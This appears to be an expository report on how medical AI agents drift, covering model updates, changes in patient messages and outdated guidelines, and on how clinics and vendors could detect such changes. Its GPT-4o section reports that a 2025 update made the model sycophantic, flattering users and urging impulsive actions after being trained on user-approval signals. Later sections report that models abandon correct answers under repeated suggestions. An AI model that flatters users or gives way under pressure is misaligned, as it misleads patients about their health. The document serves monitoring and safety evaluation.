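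In a medical product, ordinary software has to read the model's output. Suppose the blood-pressure agent's template requires a verdict of [yes] or [no] on whether a message mentions fainting, chest pain or a fall, and the software alerts a nurse whenever it finds [yes]. Chen and colleagues tested a similar instruction on the abstracts of 200 research papers. GPT-4 followed the bracket instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% of the time in June. The June version still used the brackets but capitalised the first letter, so software searching for [yes] would have missed [Yes]. The nurse would have received almost no alerts, and a test of medical knowledge would not have revealed the fault, because the model could still recognise an emergency.

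The same mechanism can also improve a product's results. GPT-4 scored 1.2% on the Wikipedia questions in March partly because the surrounding software required answers in a set format and returned an error when it could not read them, even when the model had found the right answer. The update might therefore have helped a product whose template suited the March model poorly, though it could have harmed one whose template suited that model well.

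The licensing exam is the closest of these tasks to medicine, and GPT-4's score on it fell by only 4.2 points between March and June. However, 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions must have gone from right to wrong, and at the upper figure another 4% went from wrong to right. Some of the changes are due to chance, which Chen and colleagues measured only on the opinion survey. When they ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on that survey, its answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions. A clinic that monitored only the average exam score would not have seen how many answers changed.

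### GPT-4o in April 2025

Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions because OpenAI had given them different names. In ChatGPT, however, OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly without changing its name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it there in May 2024. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

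OpenAI fine-tunes models like GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

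OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, a fuller account dated May 2, suggests that changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user feedback signal probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In some cases the model's memory of a user also added to the effect, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory does so in general.

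OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release. Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, gave generally good results, including on behaviour. Users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI's safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, with some questions about suicide and health, and OpenAI reports no failure there. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

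The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the update had trained the model partly on the same thing. The health questions may have missed it because a sycophantic model can answer a neutral question correctly and go wrong only when the user has shown a preference. For example, a model might give sound advice when asked "Should I take tonight's tablet?" but also agree with a patient who writes that she feels fine and has decided to stop her tablets.

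The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to test for sycophancy.

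Both accounts concern ChatGPT, and neither mentions companies that rent the model. A vendor renting it would have had much less evidence to work with. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI still needed two days of their reactions to judge the update. A clinic with a few thousand patients would collect that much evidence very slowly, and neither the clinic nor the vendor could have restored the old version.

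### Medical disclaimers across model generations

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tracked medical disclaimers over a longer period. They used 500 medical questions that people commonly search for, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, each with a question such as what the X-ray means. They submitted every item to each model three times and counted the responses that explicitly said the model is not a medical professional or is not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to consult a doctor did not count as a disclaimer.

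| Year of the models' release | Disclaimers, text questions | Disclaimers, images |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | No models |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 19.6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Varied widely by model |
| 2025 | 0.97% | 1.05% reported |

The 2025 figure for images does not match the results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four image models from 2025, gave disclaimers on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average over the four models is about 10%, compared with about 20% for 2023, which is close to the published figure for that year. The rate for images therefore probably halved rather than vanished. The text figures are more reliable, but their trend line, a fall of 8.1 percentage points a year, is based on four yearly averages, and the first comes from a single model.

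All the queries took place between February 27 and April 12, 2025, so the study compares successive models side by side and does not follow any one service through time. Even the 2022 figure describes GPT-3.5 Turbo as OpenAI served it in 2025. Vendors can use such a comparison to see what may happen when they replace one model with another, but not to find out whether a dated version they have stayed on has changed.

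The results for three 2024 releases of GPT-4o come closer to showing drift in a single service. Disclaimers on mammograms fell from 11.7% with the May release to 1.7% with August's and zero with November's. A product that requested the model by a name that always pointed to the latest release could have lost its disclaimers within six months, while its own code still read "gpt-4o". A vendor can prevent this by adding the disclaimer in its own software instead of relying on the model to include it.

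How much the loss of disclaimers matters depends on what else the response contains. Sharma and colleagues found that image models with higher diagnostic accuracy gave fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64), and they argue that even an accurate model should state its limits, because people may mistake fluent text for a clinician's advice. Reis and colleagues, who counted referrals as well as disclaimers, had a more reassuring result. They put 227 real patients' questions to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, and 881 of the 908 responses (97%) indicated that the patient should consult a professional. More urgent cases drew more urgent referrals. GPT-4o did most of the scoring, including of its own answers, and its agreement with two doctors was moderate to substantial.

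Newer models still include disclaimers in some answers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, found them in 82.8% of text answers overall and in every text answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With images, the rate was 28% overall and zero for those two models. Much of the difference from Sharma and colleagues' figures may come from the studies' different questions and definitions of a disclaimer. A rate from one study doesn't reliably predict how often a product with its own template will include disclaimers.

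### The paediatric comparison

Change can also make a service safer. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports an 84% improvement across model generations. The test consists of 300 questions from parents about sick children, half taken from real consultations and half written to put pressure on the model. Three small or medium-sized open-weight models averaged between 9.70 and 10.39 on a 15-point safety scale, compared with an average of 5.50 in the earlier round, described in *PediatricAnxietyBench* (Zolfaghari, 2025). Pressure from parents lowered scores by 8% in the first round but left them level or raised them in the second.

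The improvement does not survive a comparison of the two papers. Both rounds tested Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B through the same hosting company, with the same instructions. The second round only added a Mistral model. What changed was the scoring:

| Feature of the response | 2025 points | 2026 points |
|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a professional | 3 | 5 |
| Makes no definite diagnosis | 0 (a diagnosis costs 3) | 3 |
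| Gives no dose or prescription | Not scored | 2 |
| Cautious phrases | Up to 6 | Up to 3 |
| Recognises an emergency | 3 | 2 |

A reply that tells the parent to see a paediatrician and contains no diagnosis, dose or cautious phrases earns 3 points under the first formula and 10 under the second. The median score of all three models in 2026 was also 10, so the new formula could account for the entire gain.

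Zolfaghari concedes that the scorer may have differed between rounds, and says that a side-by-side test was impossible because earlier Llama versions had been withdrawn. However, the 2025 paper lists the same two model names. The hosting company may have changed what it served under those names, but neither paper offers evidence of this. Separate rates are easier to compare than totals. Definite diagnoses by the smaller Llama model fell from 14.9% to 7.7% of responses, which would be a real improvement if the search patterns behind the count stayed the same. The scoring also appears to have missed responses that recognised an emergency. It found none in either round, although in 2026 the word "urgent" or "emergency" was supposed to be enough, and it is hard to believe that 900 replies to worried parents included none.

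*Evolution of guideline-based male infertility responses by large language models* offers better evidence that a service can improve. It compares how the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepSeek answered the same questions, drawn from European urology guidelines, in 2025 and 2026. ChatGPT improved in all four scored areas, and DeepSeek improved a good deal from a lower start. Perplexity became easier to read, but its overall quality and expert-rated usefulness fell. All seven responses that raised possible safety concerns came from DeepSeek in 2025. The study follows the services over time as a patient would encounter them, but it treats each response as a single sample, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

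### Detecting a silent change from outside

Customers cannot inspect a hosted model, but they can send it the same prompts at intervals and compare the answers. Because answers vary by chance, customers need to collect a batch on each date and run a two-sample test, which estimates how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if both batches came from the same model.

*You've Changed* (2025) applies a standard test of this kind, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to linguistic features of the answers. Answer length can serve as an illustration. Let F_1(v) be the share of answers in the first batch that are no longer than v characters, and F_2(v) the same share in the second batch. The test takes the largest gap between the two:

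D = max over v of | F_1(v) − F_2(v) |

D is 0 when the two batches have identical distributions and 1 when they do not overlap. It would have been close to 1 for GPT-4's answers to the prime-number questions, which shrank from about 638 characters to four. The method could tell pairs of models apart and detected subtle changes caused by text an attacker had inserted into the prompt. The paper suggests that developers share the cost by pooling the answers they collect.

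Cost is the main obstacle to such regular checks. One public project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five hosted models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues compared three cheaper approaches on 290 slightly altered copies of small open-weight models. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher alarm score than an unchanged one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

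| What the monitor compares | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Wording of the answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Tracking token probabilities was both the cheapest method and the most accurate, and it could pick up a single step of fine-tuning.

The 2026 method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's answers, so it also works where a provider withholds the probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a model should always give its most probable first token. For a few prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that the answer switches between them from one request to the next. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. To find these prompts, the researchers send short random prompts three times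 each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then record 50 answers to each as a reference and later compare a few new answers with that reference.

Three new answers to one prompt are too few to show that a model has changed. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will match a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½) even if the model is the same. The chance of this happening on all five of five such prompts is only about one in a thousand (¼ to the fifth power). The researchers therefore used five prompts with three answers each and averaged the differences. On their test models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at about $2.20 a year. The best existing method that also needs only the model's answers reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

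Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. One was Together AI's replacement of the Mistral model, which the company confirmed in its changelog. The other seven have no such confirmation, although two may relate to the DeepSeek redirection.

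These methods have limits. About a fifth of the 131 endpoints in a wider search yielded no usable prompt, and two hid the start of the model's output. The researchers also excluded endpoints above a low price limit, so the results provide little evidence about the most expensive models. A monitor that reads only the first token will miss a setting that shortens answers without changing how they begin. A provider could in principle recognise the test prompts and answer them consistently, though discovery would damage its reputation. Providers can also make monitoring more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through the gateway OpenRouter.

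Faults that affect only some requests are even harder to detect. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, a daily check of 15 requests would have had a 93% chance of including at least one affected request. On average, though, only two or three of the 15 answers would have come from a faulty server, and the mean score for all 15 could easily have hidden the problem.

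An alarm from any of these methods shows only that the outputs have changed, so the vendor still has to rerun its clinical cases to find out whether patients are getting worse answers. The clinic can reach the base model only through the vendor's agent. It could test the agent's replies for changes in wording, but a changed template or guideline library would set off the same alarm as a changed model, so the clinic depends on the vendor to check the model alone.

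## Changing patient messages: experiments on users and wording

A change in patients' messages, called a query shift, can make an unchanged model do more harm. A vendor that sends the same test prompts every night will not notice the shift.

### When urgent messages become more common

Suppose that 2% of the messages to the blood-pressure agent are urgent. The agent mishandles 10% of urgent messages and 1% of all others, so its total error rate is 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0118, or 1.18%. Then a nearby walk-in centre closes, and urgent messages rise to 6% of the total. The error rate becomes 0.06 × 0.10 + 0.94 × 0.01 = 0.0154, or 1.54%.

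| Per 10,000 messages | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 200 | 600 |
| Urgent messages mishandled | 20 | 60 |
| Other messages mishandled | 98 | 94 |
| All messages mishandled | 118 | 154 |

The total error rate rises by about a third of a percentage point, which a clinic could easily attribute to chance, but mishandled urgent messages triple from 0.2% to 0.6% of traffic. The total doesn't show this because a missed stroke counts the same as a muddled answer about refills. If the clinic counted each mishandled urgent message as 20 ordinary errors, its expected loss per message would rise from 0.050 to 0.129.

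The shift is easier to detect in the messages than in the errors. With the usual 80% chance of detection and 5% chance of a false alarm, a clinic would need about 16,000 graded replies from each period to detect the rise in total error. It would need to sort only about 370 messages from each period by urgency to detect that urgent messages had tripled. It could then estimate the new total error rate by multiplying each category's new share of messages by its error rate in the original test and adding the results. This works only if the agent still mishandles 10% of urgent messages, and that rate may have changed if patients have also begun to write differently.

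### LENS: how far prompts shift and what the shift costs

Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied real user prompts in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. Their method, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. The prompts date from April 2023 to May 2024 and are not limited to medicine. The researchers kept about 479,000 English prompts, each the first message of a conversation, along with the model's replies.

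The study divides the prompts in three ways: into 12 equal batches by date, called "months"; into eight groups of users, based on when each user first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day; and into nine places, from California to Tokyo. Each of the 192 "settings" pairs training prompts from one source with test prompts from another, such as training on months 0 to 3 and testing on month 7.

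In each setting, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same small open-weight model, one on the training prompts and the other, called the oracle, on prompts from the same source as the test. Both copies answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie.

They also measured how far the prompts themselves had shifted. Their most sensitive measure, MAUVE, turns each prompt into an embedding (a list of numbers that reflects its meaning), groups similar embeddings and compares how common each group is among the old and new prompts. If P is the distribution of the old prompts and Q that of the new ones, MAUVE forms the mixtures λP + (1 − λ)Q for values of λ between 0 and 1. It measures how far P and Q each diverge from every mixture, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. Scores range from close to 0 for sets with almost nothing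 in common to 1 for identical sets.

A second measure, the Δ-score, is the probability that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the old prompts as a random old prompt is:

Δ(P, Q) = Pr[ D(X, P) ≤ D(Y, P) ]

Here X is an old prompt, Y is a new one, and D is how typical a prompt is of P. A score of 0.5 means no shift, and lower scores mean a larger shift. Two other measures are BLEU, which measures how much wording the old and new prompts share, and perplexity, which measures how well a model trained on the old prompts predicts the new ones. Perplexity barely distinguished real shifts from random samples.

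| Difference between training and test prompts | Settings | MAUVE | Δ-score | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 64 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| None (random samples) | 72 pairs | 0.96 | 0.50 | – | – | – |

The 81 models come from fine-tuning three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B) on each of 27 training sets. The 57,600 test prompts are 100 for each combination of the 192 settings and three base models. The total of 4.68 million training prompts counts a training set again for every setting and base model that uses it, so it includes many repeats. The 27 sets hold 5,000 or 10,000 prompts each, or about 225,000 in all.

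### What "73% average loss" means

The paper's abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". This figure is the average of the loss rates in the table. It means that the model trained on other prompts lost 73% of its comparisons with the oracle, not that its accuracy fell by 73%. A model can lose most of its comparisons by a small margin, and it can lose more of them without getting worse if the other model has improved. LENS did not measure whether any model gave more wrong answers than before.

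The results by date are the closest to drift, and they are much milder. The older model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, so it lost about 54% of those that had a winner, where two equally good models would each lose 50%. The gap tended to widen as the training prompts got older. The gap may understate the effect of new prompts, because the oracle was trained on a random sample from all the months up to the test, which included many old prompts.

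The much larger losses between user groups and places are harder to explain. By MAUVE, prompts differed less between user groups than between dates, yet the loss rate was twice as high, so something other than the measured shift probably contributed. WildChat's replies come from several OpenAI models, so the two copies may have been trained on replies from different models as well as on different prompts. Language may also have contributed, since the paper's example of a Paris prompt is in French, although the data was meant to be English only. Training two models on separate samples from the same source would have been a useful control, but the paper gives a random baseline only for the shift measures.

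These loss rates don't carry over to most commercial medical agents. The LENS models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to follow instructions from at most 10,000 examples, so those examples mattered a great deal. Providers train commercial base models on far more varied material, and vendors typically adapt them with a template and a guideline library rather than old patient messages. GPT-4o also judged general qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, not patient safety. The results are more relevant to a vendor that fine-tunes a small model on its own patients' messages, and Seegmiller and Preum mention medical dialogue as one such use.

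The shift measures are easier to reuse, because a clinic can compare this month's messages with its first month's without grading any replies. However, a single score for all messages could miss the change in the invented example above. When urgent messages rise from 2% to 6%, 96% of the mix stays the same, so the MAUVE score might barely change.

Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts to see what had changed. Later prompts tended to be longer and to include explicit formatting instructions, and heavy users often reused templates. They present this analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that people change how they write as they get used to a chatbot, and a clinic's patients might do the same.

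### Typing errors, tone and gender

Changes in wording matter most if they alter the advice while the medical facts stay the same. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Medium is the Message* by rewriting patients' messages in nine ways. They used records of 61 invented cancer patients, each with a question, and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions where the patient's sex matters. They gave every version to GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and a medical model, Palmyra-Med, and collected three replies from each. They then used Llama-3-8B to classify whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or have further clinical resources.

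A model may change its advice when asked the same question again, so the researchers measured how often that happened and subtracted it. The table shows what remained, in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The last column covers patients whom the model newly told to manage at home when clinicians had said they needed more care.

| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
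|---|---|---|
| Colourful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors in 3% of characters | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks for full stops | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces or line breaks | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

All of these increases were statistically significant. Advice to see a clinician changed less, by 0.9 to 5.4 points. A follow-up at a temperature of zero is hard to interpret. The text reports that 24% of recommendations changed and treats the baseline as zero, but the table gives the baseline as 24%.

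Changing the wording did not change overall accuracy. The models wrongly sent patients home more often, so they must have made fewer errors of the opposite kind, such as recommending unnecessary care. A clinic that tracked only accuracy would have missed this shift in errors.

Women fared worse than men. After most of the changes, the models stopped recommending a clinician visit more often for women than for men, including for women who needed one. With extra spaces in the message, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Advice to men about managing at home changed more often, but women were still more likely to be wrongly told to stay at home. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model predicted. The best model predicted gender correctly only 55% of the time, so part of the gap may depend on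 how a patient's message is written rather than on the patient's actual gender.

In another experiment, on 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases, seven of the changes (all except the two in tone) each reduced diagnostic accuracy. The average drop was about seven points, whether the model got a written summary or questioned a simulated patient.

The study made every comparison at a single moment, so it did not measure drift, but it does allow a rough estimate of what drift could do. If the share of messages in colourful language rose from 10% to 30%, the study's figure implies that the agent would wrongly send home about 1.2 more patients in every 100 (0.20 × 5.9). The share could rise if a clinic began serving younger patients or let people dictate their messages. But all four models are now old, and a language model wrote the colourful and uncertain versions, so real patients may write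 differently. A vendor would have to repeat the test on its current model to get a usable number.

### Members of the public using a chatbot

Even a stable agent can do much worse with patients than in its tests. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults conducted between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

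Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios. Three groups could consult a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, one per group), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
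|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant then named one | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% |

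Participants with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than the control group did. They named a relevant condition less often, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

The first three rows show that information was lost in both directions. Participants left out symptoms the model needed, and often overlooked the right condition when the model mentioned it. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants settled on an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

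Wording also affected the advice participants got. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

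Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human testing, did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues picked 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. They also had language models play the patients, and these simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human participants. The simulated patients were also much too consistent. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. Their success in naming conditions was unrelated to which scenarios people found difficult.

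None of this is drift, because the gap exists on the day of release. Exam questions and complete case summaries differ from the mix of messages real patients send, so a test on them does not estimate R_0. If a clinic compares six months of real conversations with the vendor's test score, it may blame a model update for errors that have been present since release. It needs a baseline from its own patients, which requires clinicians to review a sample of live cases in the first few weeks.

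The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario and weren't worrying about their own symptoms, and the models are now old. The blood-pressure agent also has an advantage over the chatbots in the study because it can look up a patient's medicines and readings, though it still depends on her to say that she fainted.

### Long conversations

A patient who doubts the first answer may come back with other ideas: could it be stress, the new tablets, something in the diet? Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested whether such suggestions wear down a correct answer. They gave 17 models questions from two medical exam collections, MedQA and MedMCQA, and from JAMA Clinical Challenges, a set of difficult real cases. In the ordinary version, the model saw all the options at once. In the conversational version, it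 first chose between the right answer and one wrong one, and the researchers then offered the other wrong answers one at a time, asking whether it wanted to stick or switch. The score after T turns is

C_T = (1/n) × Σ_i Π_t 1( ŷ_i,t = y_i )

where n is the number of questions, ŷ_i,t is the model's choice on question i at turn t (for t from 1 to T), and y_i is the right answer. The indicator 1(…) equals 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. Because the score multiplies the turns together, one wrong switch makes the whole question count as a failure. Small risks therefore add up. A model with a 10% chance of giving way at each turn would hold on through three turns only 73% of the time (0.9³).

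Average accuracy fell from 57.4% to 41.0% on MedQA, from 59.3% to 42.0% on MedMCQA and from 52.5% to 38.9% on the JAMA cases. The researchers call this the "conversation tax". These averages include many small models and some extreme results. Three of the Qwen 3 models ended at about 6% on MedQA, close to the 6.25% expected from coin flips over four turns, and at about 13% on the other two sets, close to the 12.5% expected over three turns, so they were probably not weighing the suggestions at all. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, lost only 0.8 to 2.5 points.

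GPT-5.2 had more trouble when none of the options was right. The researchers removed the correct answer, so the model should have kept choosing "none of the above" as the wrong options were suggested. It did so on 69.5% of the MedQA questions but on only about 49% in both MedMCQA and the JAMA cases. GPT-4o did so on 41.0%, 30.0% and 19.2% of the three sets, respectively. The paper also reports that such abstentions fell by an average of more than 30 points compared with showing all the options at once, but that comparison looks wrong because every model's baseline in the abstention table is identical to its ordinary accuracy, which is a different measure. The final abstention rates do not depend on that baseline.

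A good agent should still change its answer when a patient suggests the right explanation. In a two-turn test on the JAMA cases, models that had first answered "none of the above" were given one more suggestion, which was either right or wrong. GPT-5.2 accepted 92.9% of the right suggestions and 20.1% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 94.4% of the right suggestions, but also 53.0% of the wrong ones.

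The tests used multiple-choice questions, without the detail a real patient would add along the way, but they suggest that longer conversations could raise an agent's error rate even if the model and the patients' conditions stay the same. People already tend to have longer conversations about health. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyzed WildChat conversations and found that health and self-care tied with tutoring for the longest average exchange, at 3.13 turns, compared with 1.35 for translation. If the average rose after a vendor redesigned its chat window, a reference set of single questions would not show any effect on the answers.

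### Evidence from real patient traffic

The best evidence that people change what they ask comes from general chatbots. The Australian analysis found that the mix of topics changed substantially over time, with more personal and reflective conversations alongside practical tasks. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses the chat histories of individual participants, whose topics became steadily more varied, with a noticeable rise after GPT-4o's release. Health made up a 33% larger share of conversations with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and mental health a 19% larger share, while programming's share was 52% smaller. A provider update may therefore affect both f and P, as people bring more sensitive questions to a model they find more capable. The histories cannot show how much of the change came from the new model and how much from growing familiarity.

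Most studies of health conversations have looked at a single short period. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues sorted more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, all from January 2026, into 12 kinds of request. The conversations do suggest that a change of device is one likely cause of a shift in what people ask. According to the trade publication HIT Consultant, users were twice as likely on a phone as on a desktop computer to ask about current symptoms and managing a condition, and conversations about emotional wellbeing were 75% more common on phones. A clinic that put its web-based agent into a phone app might see more messages about symptoms within days.

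Messages from actual patients are scarcer. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) classifies 1,192 messages that patients sent to a chatbot during 956 visits by topic: symptoms, test results, treatments, tests to take, daily habits or something else. The study pools all the visits, but a clinic could use similar categories to compare messages from one month to the next.

*MATRI* (2026) comes closer to what a clinic would need. It compares two versions of a maternal-health assistant, one of which looked up documents before answering, and follows users for 7, 14 and 30 days. Each group had about 4,750 active users, but those using the document-based version sent 45,995 substantive messages, compared with 27,478 in the other group. Individual messages differed only modestly, though those to the document-based version were more often about maternal health and included personal details more often. Changing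 the software therefore changed what patients sent, mainly by leading them to send more. A clinic that upgrades its agent should expect a query shift, so last month's messages may not represent the ones the new version will get.

Other studies that repeat a test over time hold the messages fixed, so they cannot detect a query shift. *AI in respiratory care* put the same questions to six chatbots on seven consecutive days and found no significant change in answer quality. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* used interviews from a single centre and reports that GPT-4's agreement with the reference judgements differed significantly between September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025. This difference suggests a change in the model or in how OpenAI ran it.

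*More than Decision Support* (Cao, Dharmavaram et al., 2026) notes that research on patients' use of language models has neglected how care unfolds over time. None of these studies tracks the messages sent to one medical agent for many months while clinicians grade its replies. Without such a record, nobody can say how often query shift harms patients in practice, or whether a typical clinic should expect urgent messages to triple or hardly change.

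## Outdated medical knowledge: tests with revised evidence and withdrawn drugs

Data staleness, a form of concept drift, can make an agent's advice wrong overnight even if the agent and its patients stay the same.

Outdated information can reach a patient through the agent's base model or its guideline library. The base model was trained on text collected up to a certain date, the knowledge cutoff, and won't reflect later publications until the provider replaces it. The library is only as current as its last update. A vendor can replace a library document in an afternoon but usually can't correct the weights of a rented model.

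### A blood-pressure rule that changed in August 2025

On August 14, 2025, the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and eleven other US organisations published a new high blood pressure guideline (American College of Cardiology, *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment*, 2025). It replaced one from 2017. *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline-at-a-Glance* (Gulati, 2025) gives the old rule for adults at low risk of cardiovascular disease, and *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (American College of Cardiology, 2025) gives the new one.

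| | 2017 guideline | 2025 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk over ten years | Below 10%, by the Pooled Cohort Equations | Below 7.5%, by the PREVENT equations |
| When to start medicine | At 140/90 or above | At 130/80 or above, if 3 to 6 months of lifestyle changes have not brought it below that |

Suppose a 45-year-old woman writes to the blood-pressure agent. She has no heart disease, diabetes or kidney disease, and her ten-year risk is about 2% by either method. After six months of walking more and eating less salt, her pressure is still 134/84, and she asks whether she needs tablets. In July 2025 the agent replies that she does not need them yet and should keep going. This reply follows the 2017 rule, and the agent had passed a similar question in the vendor's test, but from August 14 the same reply contradicts the guideline.

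The old rule can persist in both the model and the library. A model trained on text from before August 2025 cannot have learned the new rule, and a model trained later will still have been trained on almost eight years of pages that repeat 140/90. If the library still holds the 2017 guideline, the search program finds the old passage and adds it to the prompt, where the template tells the model to rely on it. Even a model that had learned the new rule might then repeat the old one. The agent's tools can also be out of date. If the vendor replaces the guideline but keeps the old risk calculator, the agent will compare a score from the wrong equations with the new 7.5% limit.

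Many other answers would still be correct. *Updates in the 2025 AHA/ACC Hypertension Guideline* explains that the 2017 guideline had lowered the threshold for diagnosis to 130/80. The woman already had hypertension under that guideline, so a test question about her diagnosis would not have revealed the problem. *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines* estimates that the two guidelines agree on whether to start treatment for about 89% of US adults. Another 10.5% could newly qualify for medication if lifestyle changes fail, and only 0.1% would newly qualify for immediate treatment. A clinic that checked a few random replies could easily miss the fault.

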